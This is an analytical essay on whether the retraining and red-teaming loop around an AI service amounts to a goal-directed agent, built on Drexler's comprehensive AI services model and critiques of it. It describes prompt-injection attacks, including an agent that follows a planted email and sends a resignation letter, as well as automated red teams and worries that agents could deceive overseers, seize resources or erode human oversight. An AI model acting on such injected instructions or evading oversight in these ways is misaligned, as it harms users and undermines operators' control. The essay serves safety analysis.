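# Is the retraining and red-teaming loop around an AI service itself a goal-directed agent?

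## A bounded service, the loop that keeps it current, and the question of agency

An update loop is the repeated work that keeps an AI system effective against people trying to defeat it. Spam filters, fraud detectors and chatbot safeguards have one. Staff and software gather the attacks that got through, look for attacks that nobody outside has tried yet, retrain the system on both, test the result and replace the old version. Then the attackers change tactics, and the work starts over.

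If we provisionally define an agent as a system that chooses its actions for the sake of an outcome, no single version produced by this cycle looks like one. A spam filter takes a message and returns a score. It doesn't make plans or help shape its successor. The cycle that replaces the versions is harder to classify. Year after year, while the staff, the software and the attackers all change, it brings the rate of successful attacks back down to roughly the same target, and when one method stops working, another replaces it. People usually point to that sort of persistence when they call something goal-directed. Either the cycle is an agent, which inspecting a single version would not reveal, or the steady result has a more ordinary explanation.

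### Comprehensive AI services and the problem of opponents

The puzzle matters most for a model of advanced AI called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Drexler (2019) proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as an alternative to a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that improves itself and acts on goals that span the whole world. Drexler starts from how engineers produce AI now, through research and development that breaks up into tasks, which AI can take over one at a time. General capability then comes from a large and growing collection of services, including ones that develop other services, so an unforeseen need leads to a new service rather than a request to an all-purpose mind. The model does include agents, such as self-driving cars, as products.

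The model's basic unit is the bounded service, a system that delivers a limited result for a given task, with limited resources and in limited time. LessWrong's entry on "AI service" contrasts this with an agentic AGI, which carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system may draw on extensive knowledge of history or chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated the last sentence. Drexler considers upgrading services to be bounded work too.

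Some services, unlike translation, face an opponent, meaning someone outside the loop who changes tactics to defeat the service. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that essentially all data-mining methods assumed that the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. This assumption fails in spam and fraud detection, where a classifier can get worse quickly after release as the adversary learns to beat it. They said the only remedy then in use was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly. They proposed treating the contest as a game and computing the classifier that does best against the adversary's best strategy.

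The problem that spam filters faced in 2004 persists. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a check on the model's output, written in ordinary code, held. So some fixed defences remain effective, but learned ones that face persistent opponents seem to become outdated and therefore need an update loop.

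This raises an awkward question for CAIS about where the bound falls. One round of updating, from collecting evidence to releasing a new version, can have a budget and a deadline, but the rounds continue for as long as the opponents stay interested.

### One round, step by step

The following case and its figures are invented. A company offers an assistant that reads web pages for its users. Some pages contain instructions for the assistant that are hidden from human readers. In this kind of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will process, so that the system does what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from internal testing. A user asked a browsing agent to draft an out-of-office reply,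 but the agent came across a planted email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

To prevent this, the company in the invented case puts a filter in front of its assistant. The filter reads each page before the assistant does and blocks those that appear to contain hidden instructions. The company is the operator, meaning it runs the service and its update loop and can stop either. Each round of the loop takes a week and has six steps.

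1. Collect attacks. Staff gather the injections that real opponents planted and that slipped past the current version. Much of the evidence comes from users. Stein (2011), in slides on Facebook's defences, listed spam reports, hidden feed items and rejected friend requests among the signals the company had to work with.

2. Search for new attacks. Here the operator uses an automated red team, a program or AI model that searches for inputs on which the service fails, so that staff can repair the failures. In the invented case it makes 5,000 attempts against the current filter and 300 succeed, a rate of 6 percent. Writing injections by hand does not scale, and *PIPETTE* (2026) describes it as common practice, in industry and in research, to run an automated attacker first and then train on whatever it finds. The attackers can be substantial systems in their own right: Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*,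 describes one that OpenAI trained against a varied population of defending models, all of them learning at the same time.

3. Label them. Somebody, or some program, has to decide what counts. A recipe that tells the cook to ignore the previous step contains an instruction but no attack. The 300 successes go into the training data marked as attacks, next to harmless pages marked as harmless. A good deal of human judgement enters the loop at this point, because the labels fix what the filter will learn to block. David Freeman, an engineer at Facebook, opened his list of practical questions about such systems with how to get labels of good quality.

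4. Retrain. A training program adjusts the filter's parameters on the enlarged data. The older attacks stay in, since a filter that trains only on last week's tricks may lose its grip on last year's. Freeman called this the problem of models "forgetting the past".

5. Test. The red team attacks the retrained filter with fresh attempts, because success on the same 300 might show only that the filter had memorized them. A second test runs the filter on harmless pages and counts false alarms. The new version needs an attack success rate below 2 percent and a false alarm rate below 0.5 percent. On 5,000 fresh attempts, that allows at most 99 successes. The limit on false alarms is tighter because nearly all pages are harmless: if users open a million of them in a day, a rate of 0.5 percent means 5,000 pages wrongly blocked. Without that limit, the operator could pass the attack test with a filter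 that blocks everything.

6. Release. If the scores are good enough and a person signs off, the new version replaces the old one. If not, the old version stays in place and the next round begins with the same weaknesses still open.

The two thresholds and the signature make up the release gate, the test scores and approvals that a new version needs before it replaces the old one. The gate serves what one can call a standing aim, a target that stays in force from round to round, which here is an attack success rate below 2 percent. This number is kept in a settings file, a planning document and the memories of a few employees, not in any version of the filter. It can easily outlast every parameter of the filter that the operator first released.

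A filter that passed last week with a failure rate under 2 percent fails against 6 percent of attempts this week, even though it has not changed. The red team's attempts are harder to stop because it has new material from step one and perhaps a better underlying model. A constant threshold can therefore become harder to meet as the attacks improve. The 2 percent is also a rate against the operator's own red team. How well it predicts the rate against real opponents depends on how closely the red team's attempts resemble theirs, and nothing in the gate checks that.

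The six steps cover only the defender's share of the contest. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), described a defence that Facebook had built over several years against phishers, fraudsters and spammers, and their diagram of the cycle included the attackers. It has four phases, which *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* explains. An attack runs freely until the defenders detect it. The attackers keep the upper hand while the defenders form a response. Once the response makes the attack useless, the defenders have control until the attackers notice and mutate the attack to get around it. Stein listed this mutation first among the differences from ordinary machine learning. The diagram complicates the question of agency. The attackers help to cause every new version of the filter, yet nobody would count them as part of the operator's loop, so we can't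 find the loop's boundaries by tracing cause and effect alone.

### Where an agent might be

Anyone who suspects an agent in this arrangement has to say which part of it, or which sum of parts, the agent is.

The filter is the smallest candidate for agency and the least promising, since it only turns a page into a verdict. The invented case helpfully separates the filter from the assistant behind it. In OpenAI's browser, the model that the company retrains against attacks also clicks and types for the user, so one could easily mistake the product's agency for agency in the loop.

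The automated red team has a better claim to being an agent. It tries an attack, observes the result and tries something else. OpenAI's automated attacker can also send a draft injection to a simulator, receive a trace of how the target would react, and revise the draft several times before using it. This is at least close to planning in the ordinary sense. But the red team works toward successful attacks. If it is the agent, then the loop contains an agent whose aim is opposite to the standing aim, and the low attack rate still needs explaining.

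A third possibility is the pipeline without people, meaning the scripts that launch the red team, pass its results to the training program and compute the scores. Such a pipeline need not be advanced. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) presented a group of spam classifiers that could detect when its performance might be slipping and retrain itself without manual intervention. Few people would call that group an agent, so if a pipeline of 2026 is one, it must be for some reason other than the absence of people.

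If the staff are included, goals become easy to find, perhaps too easy. The engineers want the filter to work, and the person who signs wants no embarrassing failures. The pipeline with its staff might have an aim beyond these, or it might just be people using tools for their own aims. The operator as a whole is a larger candidate, because it includes the executives who chose the 2 percent and could change it or close the product. People often say that a company wants or has decided something, and some of them mean it literally.

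Finally, the individual people may be the only agents here. The labellers label because it is their job, the scripts run on a schedule, and together they produce a low attack rate, much as trading produces a market price that no trader set. On this view, the loop tends toward a low attack rate, and calling that its goal is shorthand.

### Three questions inside one

Arguments about these candidates tend to go wrong because "is the loop an agent?" bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

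One question is whether the loop has a goal. A threshold in a settings file is a target, but a target that people set for a process may not be a goal of the process. It helps to ask what would happen if retraining stopped working and the filter missed the gate five weeks running. In the invented case, the scripts would keep retraining and failing, while the staff would look for another method, such as a different kind of filter or a limit on what the assistant may do after reading an untrusted page. So whether the loop finds new ways to reach its target depends on whether the staff are part of it.

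Another question is whether the loop is a single entity. One part attacks, another defends, and quite possibly an outside firm does the labelling. The parts can have goals without the whole having one. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) summarizes the CAIS model as holding that a system of rational agents need not itself behave like a rational agent, since its members can compete with and criticize one another. Ngo doubts that this separation would last, because he expects pressure for efficiency to remove people from the work and merge narrow systems into one that makes decisions and takes actions. If he is right, a loop could become a single entity gradually, with no particular release at which it changed.

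The last question is whether the loop is dangerous in the way people fear agents are. They fear that systems with open-ended goals might gather resources, deceive their overseers or resist being switched off, because these steps help with almost any open-ended goal. Being an agent in a weaker sense doesn't imply such behavior. Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, conceded that "agent" has no sharp definition and said he was inclined to use the word for a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars fit that description, and nobody expects them to resist being switched off.

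Harm does not require agency. The invented red team produces a file of 300 working attacks every week, and a thief who copied it could do plenty of damage even if the loop contained no agent. Proof that the loop has a goal would therefore not show that it is dangerous, and a good safety record would not rule out a goal. A defender of CAIS can't settle whether the loop is an agent by calling it a service, because Drexler writes that no bright line separates agents from non-agents and warns that services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

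## The argument that updating a service is itself a bounded service

In the CAIS model, an update loop is a string of separate jobs, each with a budget and a deadline, and nothing in the string has to be an agent. Drexler spreads the case for this over many sections of *Reframing Superintelligence*. He wrote the report as a series of online documents between 2016 and 2018 and made only a modest effort to harmonize their terms, so a reader has to assemble the argument. It comes to four premises:

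1. Providing a service and developing the system that provides it are different tasks.
2. If a task is bounded, then developing, monitoring and upgrading a system for that task are bounded tasks as well.
3. A training system gives out rewards and does not seek them, so developers, training systems and trained agents have different purposes.
4. Services that develop services improve one another, and none of them has to improve itself.

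If all four hold, keeping a service up to date requires no agents other than the people who order the work and any limited agents they choose to build, however long the work continues.

### Running a filter and building one

Drexler separates a product from its development in section I.6, where he writes that "stable systems build stable systems". A translation service doesn't need to contain the machinery for developing translation services. Its developers can use far more data, computing power and time to build it than it will use on any one job. Because the service stays fixed after release, they can test it thoroughly beforehand. In section 12.6, Drexler contrasts this with the usual picture of AGI, in which the developer and the thing it develops are parts of one opaque, self-modifying agent.

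The invented filter fits this description. It classifies the same page the same way on Monday and Thursday because it doesn't learn between releases. If an engineer switched off the training program, the filter would keep blocking pages until opponents found a way around it.

This shows that different systems can do the two tasks, but one system can also do both. The spam classifiers of 2009 that could retrain themselves did so, and in section 18.9 Drexler warns that such levels can collapse into one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a subtler case in which a trained system with an external memory may be able to plan separately from the procedure that trained it. An automated red team that kept notes on which tricks had worked would be such a system, even if its parameters never changed.

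### How a fleet of copies learns

In Section 16 of the report, Drexler uses self-driving cars to explain how experience gets from a product back to its developers. Each car drives on fixed software and records what it encounters. The manufacturer pools the records, trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. Drexler uses the term "fleet learning" for this method, which differs from the way people often imagine a robot learning, from its own experience as a person does. When he wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with the necessary hardware.

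With N copies of a service in use, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N as long as it would with one copy, and the training cost per copy is 1/N of the total. If developers promptly correct the cause of a new kind of error, the chance that any particular copy will encounter that error is at most 1/N.

Suppose 200,000 people use the assistant, each with a copy of the filter. One user falls for a planted instruction and reports it, the staff add it to the training data, and after the next release all 200,000 have the fix. If that user was the only victim, the risk per copy was 1 in 200,000.

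This last calculation doesn't hold when someone is attacking the service. A rare road hazard doesn't become more common because one car mishandled it, but an attacker who gets an injection past one copy of the filter has good reason to plant it widely before the next release, since the copies are identical and it will get past all of them. If 10,000 users open a page containing it during the week, the risk per copy is 1 in 20. Central learning is still the sensible arrangement, but Drexler's bound depends on prompt correction, and weekly updates are too slow when attackers work in hours.

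### Whether the work of building is bounded

In section 8, Drexler argues that powerful optimization for a bounded task makes an AI system less dangerous, whereas writers on AI risk often treat powerful optimization as a source of danger. Fitting a vehicle to one job removes what the job doesn't need, which is why a race car can't carry a load of passengers. Similarly, optimizing an AI system removes abilities its task doesn't need, if its objective covers a limited time and scope and penalizes resource use.

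In section 8.6, Drexler applies this to the builders. He argues that designing and optimizing a system for a given task, on given machines and in an acceptably short time, doesn't require open-ended activity in the world, and that designing the systems that do this work doesn't either. In section 19.6, he extends the claim to consulting users, monitoring quality, pooling data and upgrading.

In the filter loop, the red team makes its 5,000 attempts and stops. The training program works through a fixed set of pages with a fixed amount of computing time. Neither job is scored on anything that happens after it ends.

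Drexler writes that such work "can itself be framed" as bounded, which is a claim about what developers can do and will usually find convenient. Section 8.4 also requires the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and to penalize resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. The filter loop meets these conditions only in part. The budget caps machine time, and the gate checks the average false alarm rate. A rate of 0.4 percent passes, even if the false alarms include every page of a small website whose owner has done nothing wrong.

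Shah, who defends much of the CAIS model, rejected a simpler defence of the premise, which is that services aren't rational agents. The usual standard of rationality here comes from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, the agent acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. In section 6.4 Drexler shows that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts satisfies them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no other choice to be inconsistent with. Shah argued that a service can be fully rational, or nearly so, for a bounded utility function, and that the bound distinguishes it from the AGI that people fear.

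That makes the argument depend heavily on the bound, which Ngo questioned. Suppose a service could do its bounded task better by seizing extra resources. Ngo argued that if it wouldn't seize them, it isn't rational by its own utility function, and if it would, it seems unsafe. Shah accepted that it would. He explained that he meant a bound on time, so that only outcomes before some deadline count. The hope was that no service could seize large resources and use them before its deadline.

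How much protection a deadline gives depends on how fast the service can act. A retraining job that ends on Friday and can take actions outside its own machines would gain nothing from a scheme that delivers a new data centre in three months. But it might be able to borrow idle machines elsewhere on the company's network in ten minutes and use them before Friday. The deadline therefore rules out only slow schemes, and it rules out fewer as systems get faster. The operator needs the penalty on resource use from section 8.4, or ordinary access controls, to guard against quick ones.

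If U₁ is the value of what happens in the first week, U₂ the value in the second, and so on, each week's retraining job maximizes the expected value of its own term. No job has the sum U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + … as its objective, although whoever set the 2 percent target presumably cares about something like that sum. If one week's filter had no effect on later weeks, the weekly jobs would choose the same filters as a single planner maximizing the sum, and nobody could tell from the filters which had chosen them. When opponents respond to each version, one week's filter does affect later weeks, so the weekly jobs and the planner could choose differently.

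Shah ran into a related difficulty in an exchange with Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety. Shah imagined splitting a long task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and hands over a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and he said at first that the combination would not pursue the subgoals people worry about, such as deceiving anyone who might interfere. Dai asked why a bounded plan maker couldn't write a plan that included exactly that. Shah conceded that he had said the wrong thing and suggested that the subgoals would be one level up, in the plan and not in the service. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, but admitted that he couldn't really say why. People can at least read a plan before anyone carries it out. Still, Dai's question exposes a limit of section 8.6, which bounds the work of making something but not the reach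 of the result, so an hour's work can produce a plan for ten years.

### Who seeks the reward

The automated red team may well have been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training program lets a system act, gives the result a number called a reward, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Using reward in this way does not by itself show that the whole retraining and red-teaming loop has reward as its goal.

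Against this, Drexler distinguishes the development process, the training system and the trained agent (section 18.3). The training system runs agents, records how they perform and produces improved versions. The agents receive the rewards, while for the training system, running them only uses up resources (18.4). Rewards also don't measure what anybody values. When DeepMind researchers trained agents on many Atari games, they couldn't add up scores from different games as if all points were equal, and had to keep rescaling them to get a useful training signal (18.5).

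Suppose the red team in the invented case gets a reward of 1 when an injection passes the filter and 0 when it fails. After enough training, its behaviour tends toward successful attacks. If the two numbers were swapped, the same training program would run just as well but would train the red team to fail. The developers have a different goal, which is to get a list of weaknesses to repair.

The premise establishes that an aim at one level needn't carry over to another, but not that the top level has no aim. In section 18.3, Drexler writes that the levels differ in their "implicit goals", and he counts development processes, which include update loops, among the levels. By his wording, an update loop may therefore have an implicit goal, though it remains unclear what having one means.

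Drexler comes closest to an answer in section 18.7. He suggests that if we insist on viewing learning algorithms as agents, we can think of them as competing for the approval of developers, who keep some, modify others and discard the rest. The release gate treats versions of the filter in much the same way. On this account, the top-level aim belongs to whoever approves the versions. This fits the invented company well as long as a person signs off each release. If the gate were reduced to two thresholds in a script, the approval would be a decision somebody made once, perhaps years earlier.

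If a trained system needn't share the purposes of the people and programs that produced it, it could also have purposes that nobody chose. Shah said he would still worry about inner optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective that may differ from the one used in training.

### Services that build services

Every service has a developer, and that developer may itself be an AI service, which raises the question of who develops the developer. Drexler answers in a parenthesis in section 6.6 that the regress is "loopy, not infinite". In the filter case, no service rewrites itself, however far back one traces the loop. A training program produces the filter, and engineers improve the training program with the help of a coding model. That model came out of another training program, which engineers had improved with an earlier coding model.

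In Section 10.5, Drexler concludes that AI progress as a whole could speed up further progress, with each hour of human effort producing more and more, and still have "no locus of activity" that corresponds to self-improvement. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives a historical example. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand for every family of models. Software such as Theano then automated the derivation, which let far more people do the work and made the field better at improving its own products, without Theano improving itself.

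This is a convincing account of a research field, but it fits the filter loop less well. Section 10.5 relies on activities being only loosely coupled, like those of separate research groups, whereas the red team and the filter respond to each other every week. In section 10.7, Drexler lists "tightly coupled configurations" of research and development components among the places where unsafe agent behaviour might arise unintentionally. He almost certainly had something more dangerous in mind than a weekly filter update, but his argument about loose coupling still gives no reassurance about a tightly coupled loop.

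The premise also addresses a somewhat different worry, because Drexler was arguing against the idea of an AGI that becomes powerful by rewriting itself. People who suspect there is an agent in the filter loop point to the loop's persistence, and a system can keep returning to a target for years without improving itself.

Developments at the AI companies could also weaken the premise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this trend, if it went far enough, would lead to a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. If it did happen, Drexler could still reply that somebody ordered the task of designing a successor, but he would find it harder to maintain that no single part of the process corresponds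 to a self.

### People inside and outside the loop

Competition might push people out of AI development because they are slow. In section 24, Drexler argues that safety needn't suffer, because people can guide and monitor development from outside the loop without delaying it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching such things as the flow of information and resources, so that someone can step in. Participation, by contrast, means acting inside the loop, where others may have to wait.

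In the invented company, the executives who chose the 2 percent are guiding, and an employee who checks what the red team does with its access is monitoring. The labellers and the person who signs off are participating, because the round cannot proceed until they do their part.

But Drexler makes this argument only for basic research, meaning work on algorithms, training methods and tools whose results needn't affect the world directly. In section 24.7 he excludes "world-oriented applications" and says many of them will need repeated development with extensive human involvement. A filter that faces live opponents is such an application. Each release changes what users can open and what attackers try next, and delay helps the attackers. If labelling and sign-off take four days of a seven-day round, a company that dropped them could finish in three, and a new trick would stay useful for less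 than half as long. The company therefore faces a trade-off between speed and human involvement, which section 24 avoids for basic research.

For applications, Drexler offers ways to use human attention more efficiently. In Section 23.9, he suggests that a system consult people when it predicts that they will care about a matter but can't predict whether they would approve. The filter's operator might send staff the 30 doubtful cases out of 300 and let a program label the rest. Drexler expects such help to offset the temptation to hurry "to some extent".

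Shah and Ngo disagreed about what would happen to the remaining human checks. Shah thought that machines would take over tactical decisions that need a quick response, but that people would keep nearly all the important ones for a long time, because a check adds little delay when an AI adviser has already done most of the thinking. Ngo replied that a person in that position is only holding a finger over the stop button while the AI acts on its own. A weekly filter release could count as either a tactical decision or an important one. It would help to know how often the person who approves releases refuses a version that has met both thresholds. If that has never happened in several years of releases, Ngo's description looks right.

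This argument doesn't prove that services working together can't form an agent, and Drexler doesn't claim that it does. He found no bright line between agents and non-agents, and in section 14.8 he adds that there is none between rational maximization and reactive behaviour shaped by blind evolution. He therefore calls for research into designs that keep systems stable and transparent, and into the characteristics of systems that might become agent-like. The four premises can make agency less likely in a given loop, but how much less likely depends on the loop, especially on whether anything in it carries plans from one round to the next.

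### What Drexler has written since

In 2023 Drexler reassessed the report in light of large language models. He judged that its abstract model of AI development still fitted well, though the technology looked nothing like what he had anticipated. Companies were using language models to generate training data for other language models and to provide feedback that people used to give, which matched his picture of services that help to develop services. He also stood by his account of reward, writing that a reward in training leads to a change in a model's parameters, but the model does not seek such changes.

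In the retrospective, he also warned that language models can imitate all sorts of characters, so they could readily act like a dangerous agent whether or not it was rational for them to do so. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though AI services had made them less valuable. He added that Darwinian pressures bring out agent-like tendencies over evolutionary time, and that AI evolution can be fast. He was writing about language models in general, but a weekly loop that produces variants and keeps the best goes through 52 rounds of selection a year.

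Drexler returned to evolution in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), an essay now titled *The Resource Frame*. It starts from the fact that biological evolution produced every intelligence people knew before AI. Animals descend from an unbroken chain of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else about them. In machine learning, Drexler argues, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures according to how well they do a task, and whole systems don't have to survive to pass anything on.

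This holds for a version of the filter, which the operator discards as soon as a better one passes the gate. It is less clear for the loop. The loop includes a training procedure, which an operator will keep if it holds attacks down and replace if it doesn't. That is still selection for usefulness, as Drexler says, but here the useful loops also survive, so those still running after ten years are mostly the ones that did their job.

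Drexler's most recent summary is *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. It drew attention from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who credited Drexler in his newsletter with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services (Clark 2026, *Import AI 441*). Drexler discloses that Anthropic's model Claude summarized the core of his earlier essays and that he steered and edited the result, so its exact wording is less reliable evidence of his views than the wording of the 2019 report.

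Drexler's premises are recognizably the same. Developers train a model and then deploy it frozen, so it does its work without modifying itself. He now says that developers can maintain this pattern "wherever it is useful", which leaves room for cases where it isn't. On self-improvement, he asks, "where is the self?" He argues that completing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, and that plans can include plans for their own revision.

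In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he also concedes to his critics that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves. But he argues that such goals come from design choices and the structure of tasks, and that high capability doesn't require them.

The designers of an update loop control only part of its structure. They can cap the budget of each round and require a person to approve each update, but attackers determine how long the rounds continue. In Section 19 of the 2019 report, Drexler associates the drive for resources and self-preservation with goals "of indefinite scope and duration". The goal of keeping successful injections below 2 percent is narrow in scope but indefinite in duration, so it falls between those goals and the tasks he calls bounded.

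## The objection that a lasting loop working against opponents is an agent

The operator in the filter case has to keep successful injections below 2 percent for as long as anyone plants them, which may be forever. Someone who doubts Drexler's account can therefore argue that calling each week's work a bounded service may describe only how the operator schedules it, and that the weeks together may amount to one long pursuit of a single goal.

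No well-known text makes this objection in full, so the version here is a reconstruction. Its parts come from critics of CAIS and from an older debate about whether advanced AI could remain a mere tool. It has four premises:

1. An update loop keeps a standing aim.
2. It selects changes to the service by their effect on that aim.
3. Opponents who adapt force it to go on selecting without end, and over an open range of tactics.
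4. Whatever does these things is a goal-directed agent, however its operator packages the work.

It follows that the update loop is a goal-directed agent.

The filter loop has a standing aim, at least in the minimal sense that every round uses the same 2 percent figure. It also selects among versions of the filter, although less directly than the argument suggests, because a version passes the gate based on its performance against the operator's own red team. Its effect on real attackers shows up only in later rounds, when users report what it missed.

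The operator can't list every tactic attackers might use in advance. An attacker whose hidden text stops working may put the instructions in an image or split them across three pages. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes a related argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom doubted that special-purpose software could cover every job in an economy, partly because some jobs would change before programmers had finished. He saw a great advantage in software that could discover and learn new tasks by itself. In the filter loop, though, attackers can keep inventing tactics while the scripts can only retrain, so any other response has to come from the staff.

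Most of the dispute is about the last premise, that anything which does all this is an agent. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) takes Drexler's distinction to be about a system's goals and not its knowledge. On this reading, software is more agent-like when its goals cover many domains and long periods. The filter loop's goal covers one domain, and although the loop runs for a long time, its goal covers only a week at a time, since each week's score counts only that week's attempts.

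*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the objection more support by linking success at long tasks to wanting things. It also accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless someone puts them in a scaffold (software that surrounds a model and prompts it) designed to produce such preferences. If a scaffold can supply the coherence that a model lacks, an update loop might do the same for a filter. But the concession is about scaffolds that somebody built for that purpose, and a correlation between wanting and success at long tasks doesn't make such success the definition of wanting.

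### How competition could make a loop more agent-like

Gwern was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. On Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would score best and shows it to a person, who can use or ignore it, whereas an agent calculates the action and carries it out. By this test, the filter's pipeline looks like a tool as long as a person decides on each release, and like an agent once a script installs every version that passes.

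Gwern expects pressure to remove people from the loop because they are slow. His argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, faster software can at most double the system's speed. In the filter's seven-day round, dropping the four days of human work would make the round a little over twice as fast. If better machines did their share in three hours instead of three days, the round would take 99 hours, 96 of them human work, and dropping that work would make it 33 times as fast. So the faster the machines get, the more speed the loop would gain from removing people. The benefit of speed would level off at some point, since updating every three hours gains little against attackers who need a day to find a new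 trick.

Gwern's other argument is that acting improves learning, because a system that can pick its own data needs less of it. One example is finding the point on a line where the right answer changes from yes to no. A system given random examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the point to within an error of ε. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. The red team gives the filter a similar advantage by looking for pages the filter currently gets wrong instead of waiting for users to come across them.

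Running the loop against opponents doesn't take much agency. One reader who worked in high-frequency trading replied that picking training examples is far from full autonomy. He counted trading programs among the most autonomous AI in use, and said they could take only a narrow range of actions. The red team likewise chooses which pages to try but can't switch to other work.

The closest precedent for the full objection is a footnote in Gwern's essay. Gwern writes that Google is doubtless always testing variants of Maps on its users. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and their phones send the results back. Maps thus has a reward (visits) and a wide set of actions to explore. Gwern concludes that, from an abstract point of view, a product designed as a tool has evolved into a "secret agent" through its commercial use. The filter loop has the same structure, with releases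 in place of tests and the attack rate in place of visits. But Google can judge a variant by how users respond to it, while a new version of the filter must pass its gate before anyone outside encounters it. An operator that tried two filters on live traffic and kept the one with fewer reported attacks would remove that difference.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo started from the same pressure to remove people and asked what would replace them. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, and it may give the replacement system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous. Something also has to decide which services to combine for a new task. Ngo accepted that developers can train many services to be short-sighted by scoring them only on what happens within short episodes.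 But he thought an overseer that allocates other services would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans.

The filter case contains a small version of this job. When the filter misses the gate five weeks in a row, staff currently choose between retraining it again and redesigning it, which may take two months to improve results. A program scored on weekly results would have no incentive to choose the redesign, so an operator who wanted to automate the decision would be tempted to score the program over a longer period. Ngo guessed that Drexler would break the overseer itself into bounded services. Shah said he would argue the same, and the two agreed that their real disagreement was about how well such tasks can be broken up.

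### Whether separate services can do the same work

Gwern assumes that a system improves by acting on its own learning process. Shah replied that under CAIS, separate services would improve the system, as they already improve the filter.

He also conceded much of Gwern's conclusion. He expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services, because in computer vision and language processing, single networks trained from input to output had already replaced systems assembled from separate parts. Drexler disagreed. In section 17 of his report, he argues that broad ability involves many different tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, and that systems composed of focused parts are usually easier to train and more robust. In emails that Shah published with his permission, he added that skills such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek probably have few direct links. This is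 persuasive for chemistry and Greek, but the red team and the filter work on the same pages, which makes them much better candidates for merging.

At present, staff can open and read the 300-page file that the red team gives the training program. If the operator trained the two as one network, they might exchange strings of numbers instead, and nobody could easily tell what the red team had found. Shah expected that, in general, the more tightly developers integrate services, the harder it becomes to work out what a given service can't know or to notice malicious behaviour. The safeguards in CAIS depend on being able to do both. But he distinguished being opaque from having goals, since an opaque, merged system might still perform one bounded task without any long-term plan. Integration would therefore remove some of the evidence that a loop isn't an agent, but it wouldn't show that the loop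 is one.

Shah's exchange with Dai about the plan maker and the plan executor suggests a more direct test, which is whether the system as a whole has been optimized until all of it serves one goal. Shah said that an AGI agent in Drexler's sense results from such optimization, whereas the pair would pursue whatever somebody asked for. In the filter loop, training optimizes the filter for one thing and the red team for another. Only the staff optimize the loop as a whole, when they replace a part because the results are poor.

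One of Shah's remarks still favours the objection. In the discussion of Ngo's comments, he said it makes little sense to attribute a preference ordering (a ranking of outcomes) to current trained policies, the rules of behaviour that reinforcement learning produces. He found it more reasonable to attribute one to the training process and the policy together. A filter and the loop that retrains it form a similar pair. But Shah made the remark in passing, and a system can rank outcomes without planning to bring any of them about.

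### From a chain of bounded tasks to one pursuit

Readers raised the problem of opponents in the comments on Shah's summary of CAIS. One doubted that an AI police force made of services would be as effective as one made of agents. Shah answered that checking surveillance for rule-breaking is a bounded task. Another reader asked who would deal with the people who got past the surveillance. Shah admitted that this was less clear, but hoped that developers could break even police work into subtasks that no longer look like an agent's work. The objector will say that only the appearance may have changed. Whether that is right depends on how the subtasks are combined, which is easier to see in simpler cases than police work.

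If the filter loop is an agent, the reason can't be that it lasts a long time. A stairwell lamp might stay lit for forty years because successive caretakers replace the bulb whenever it burns out. Their work has a constant target and no end, but hardly anyone would say that the replacements add up to an agent in addition to the caretakers. A device with a light sensor and a supply of spare bulbs could do the job, and each replacement would be the same if it were the only one.

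The lamp has no opponent, but adding one would make the machine's task harder without giving the machine the ability to think of new ways to do it. If a thief starts stealing the bulbs, the machine will keep replacing them, while a caretaker will eventually fit a cage over the lamp.

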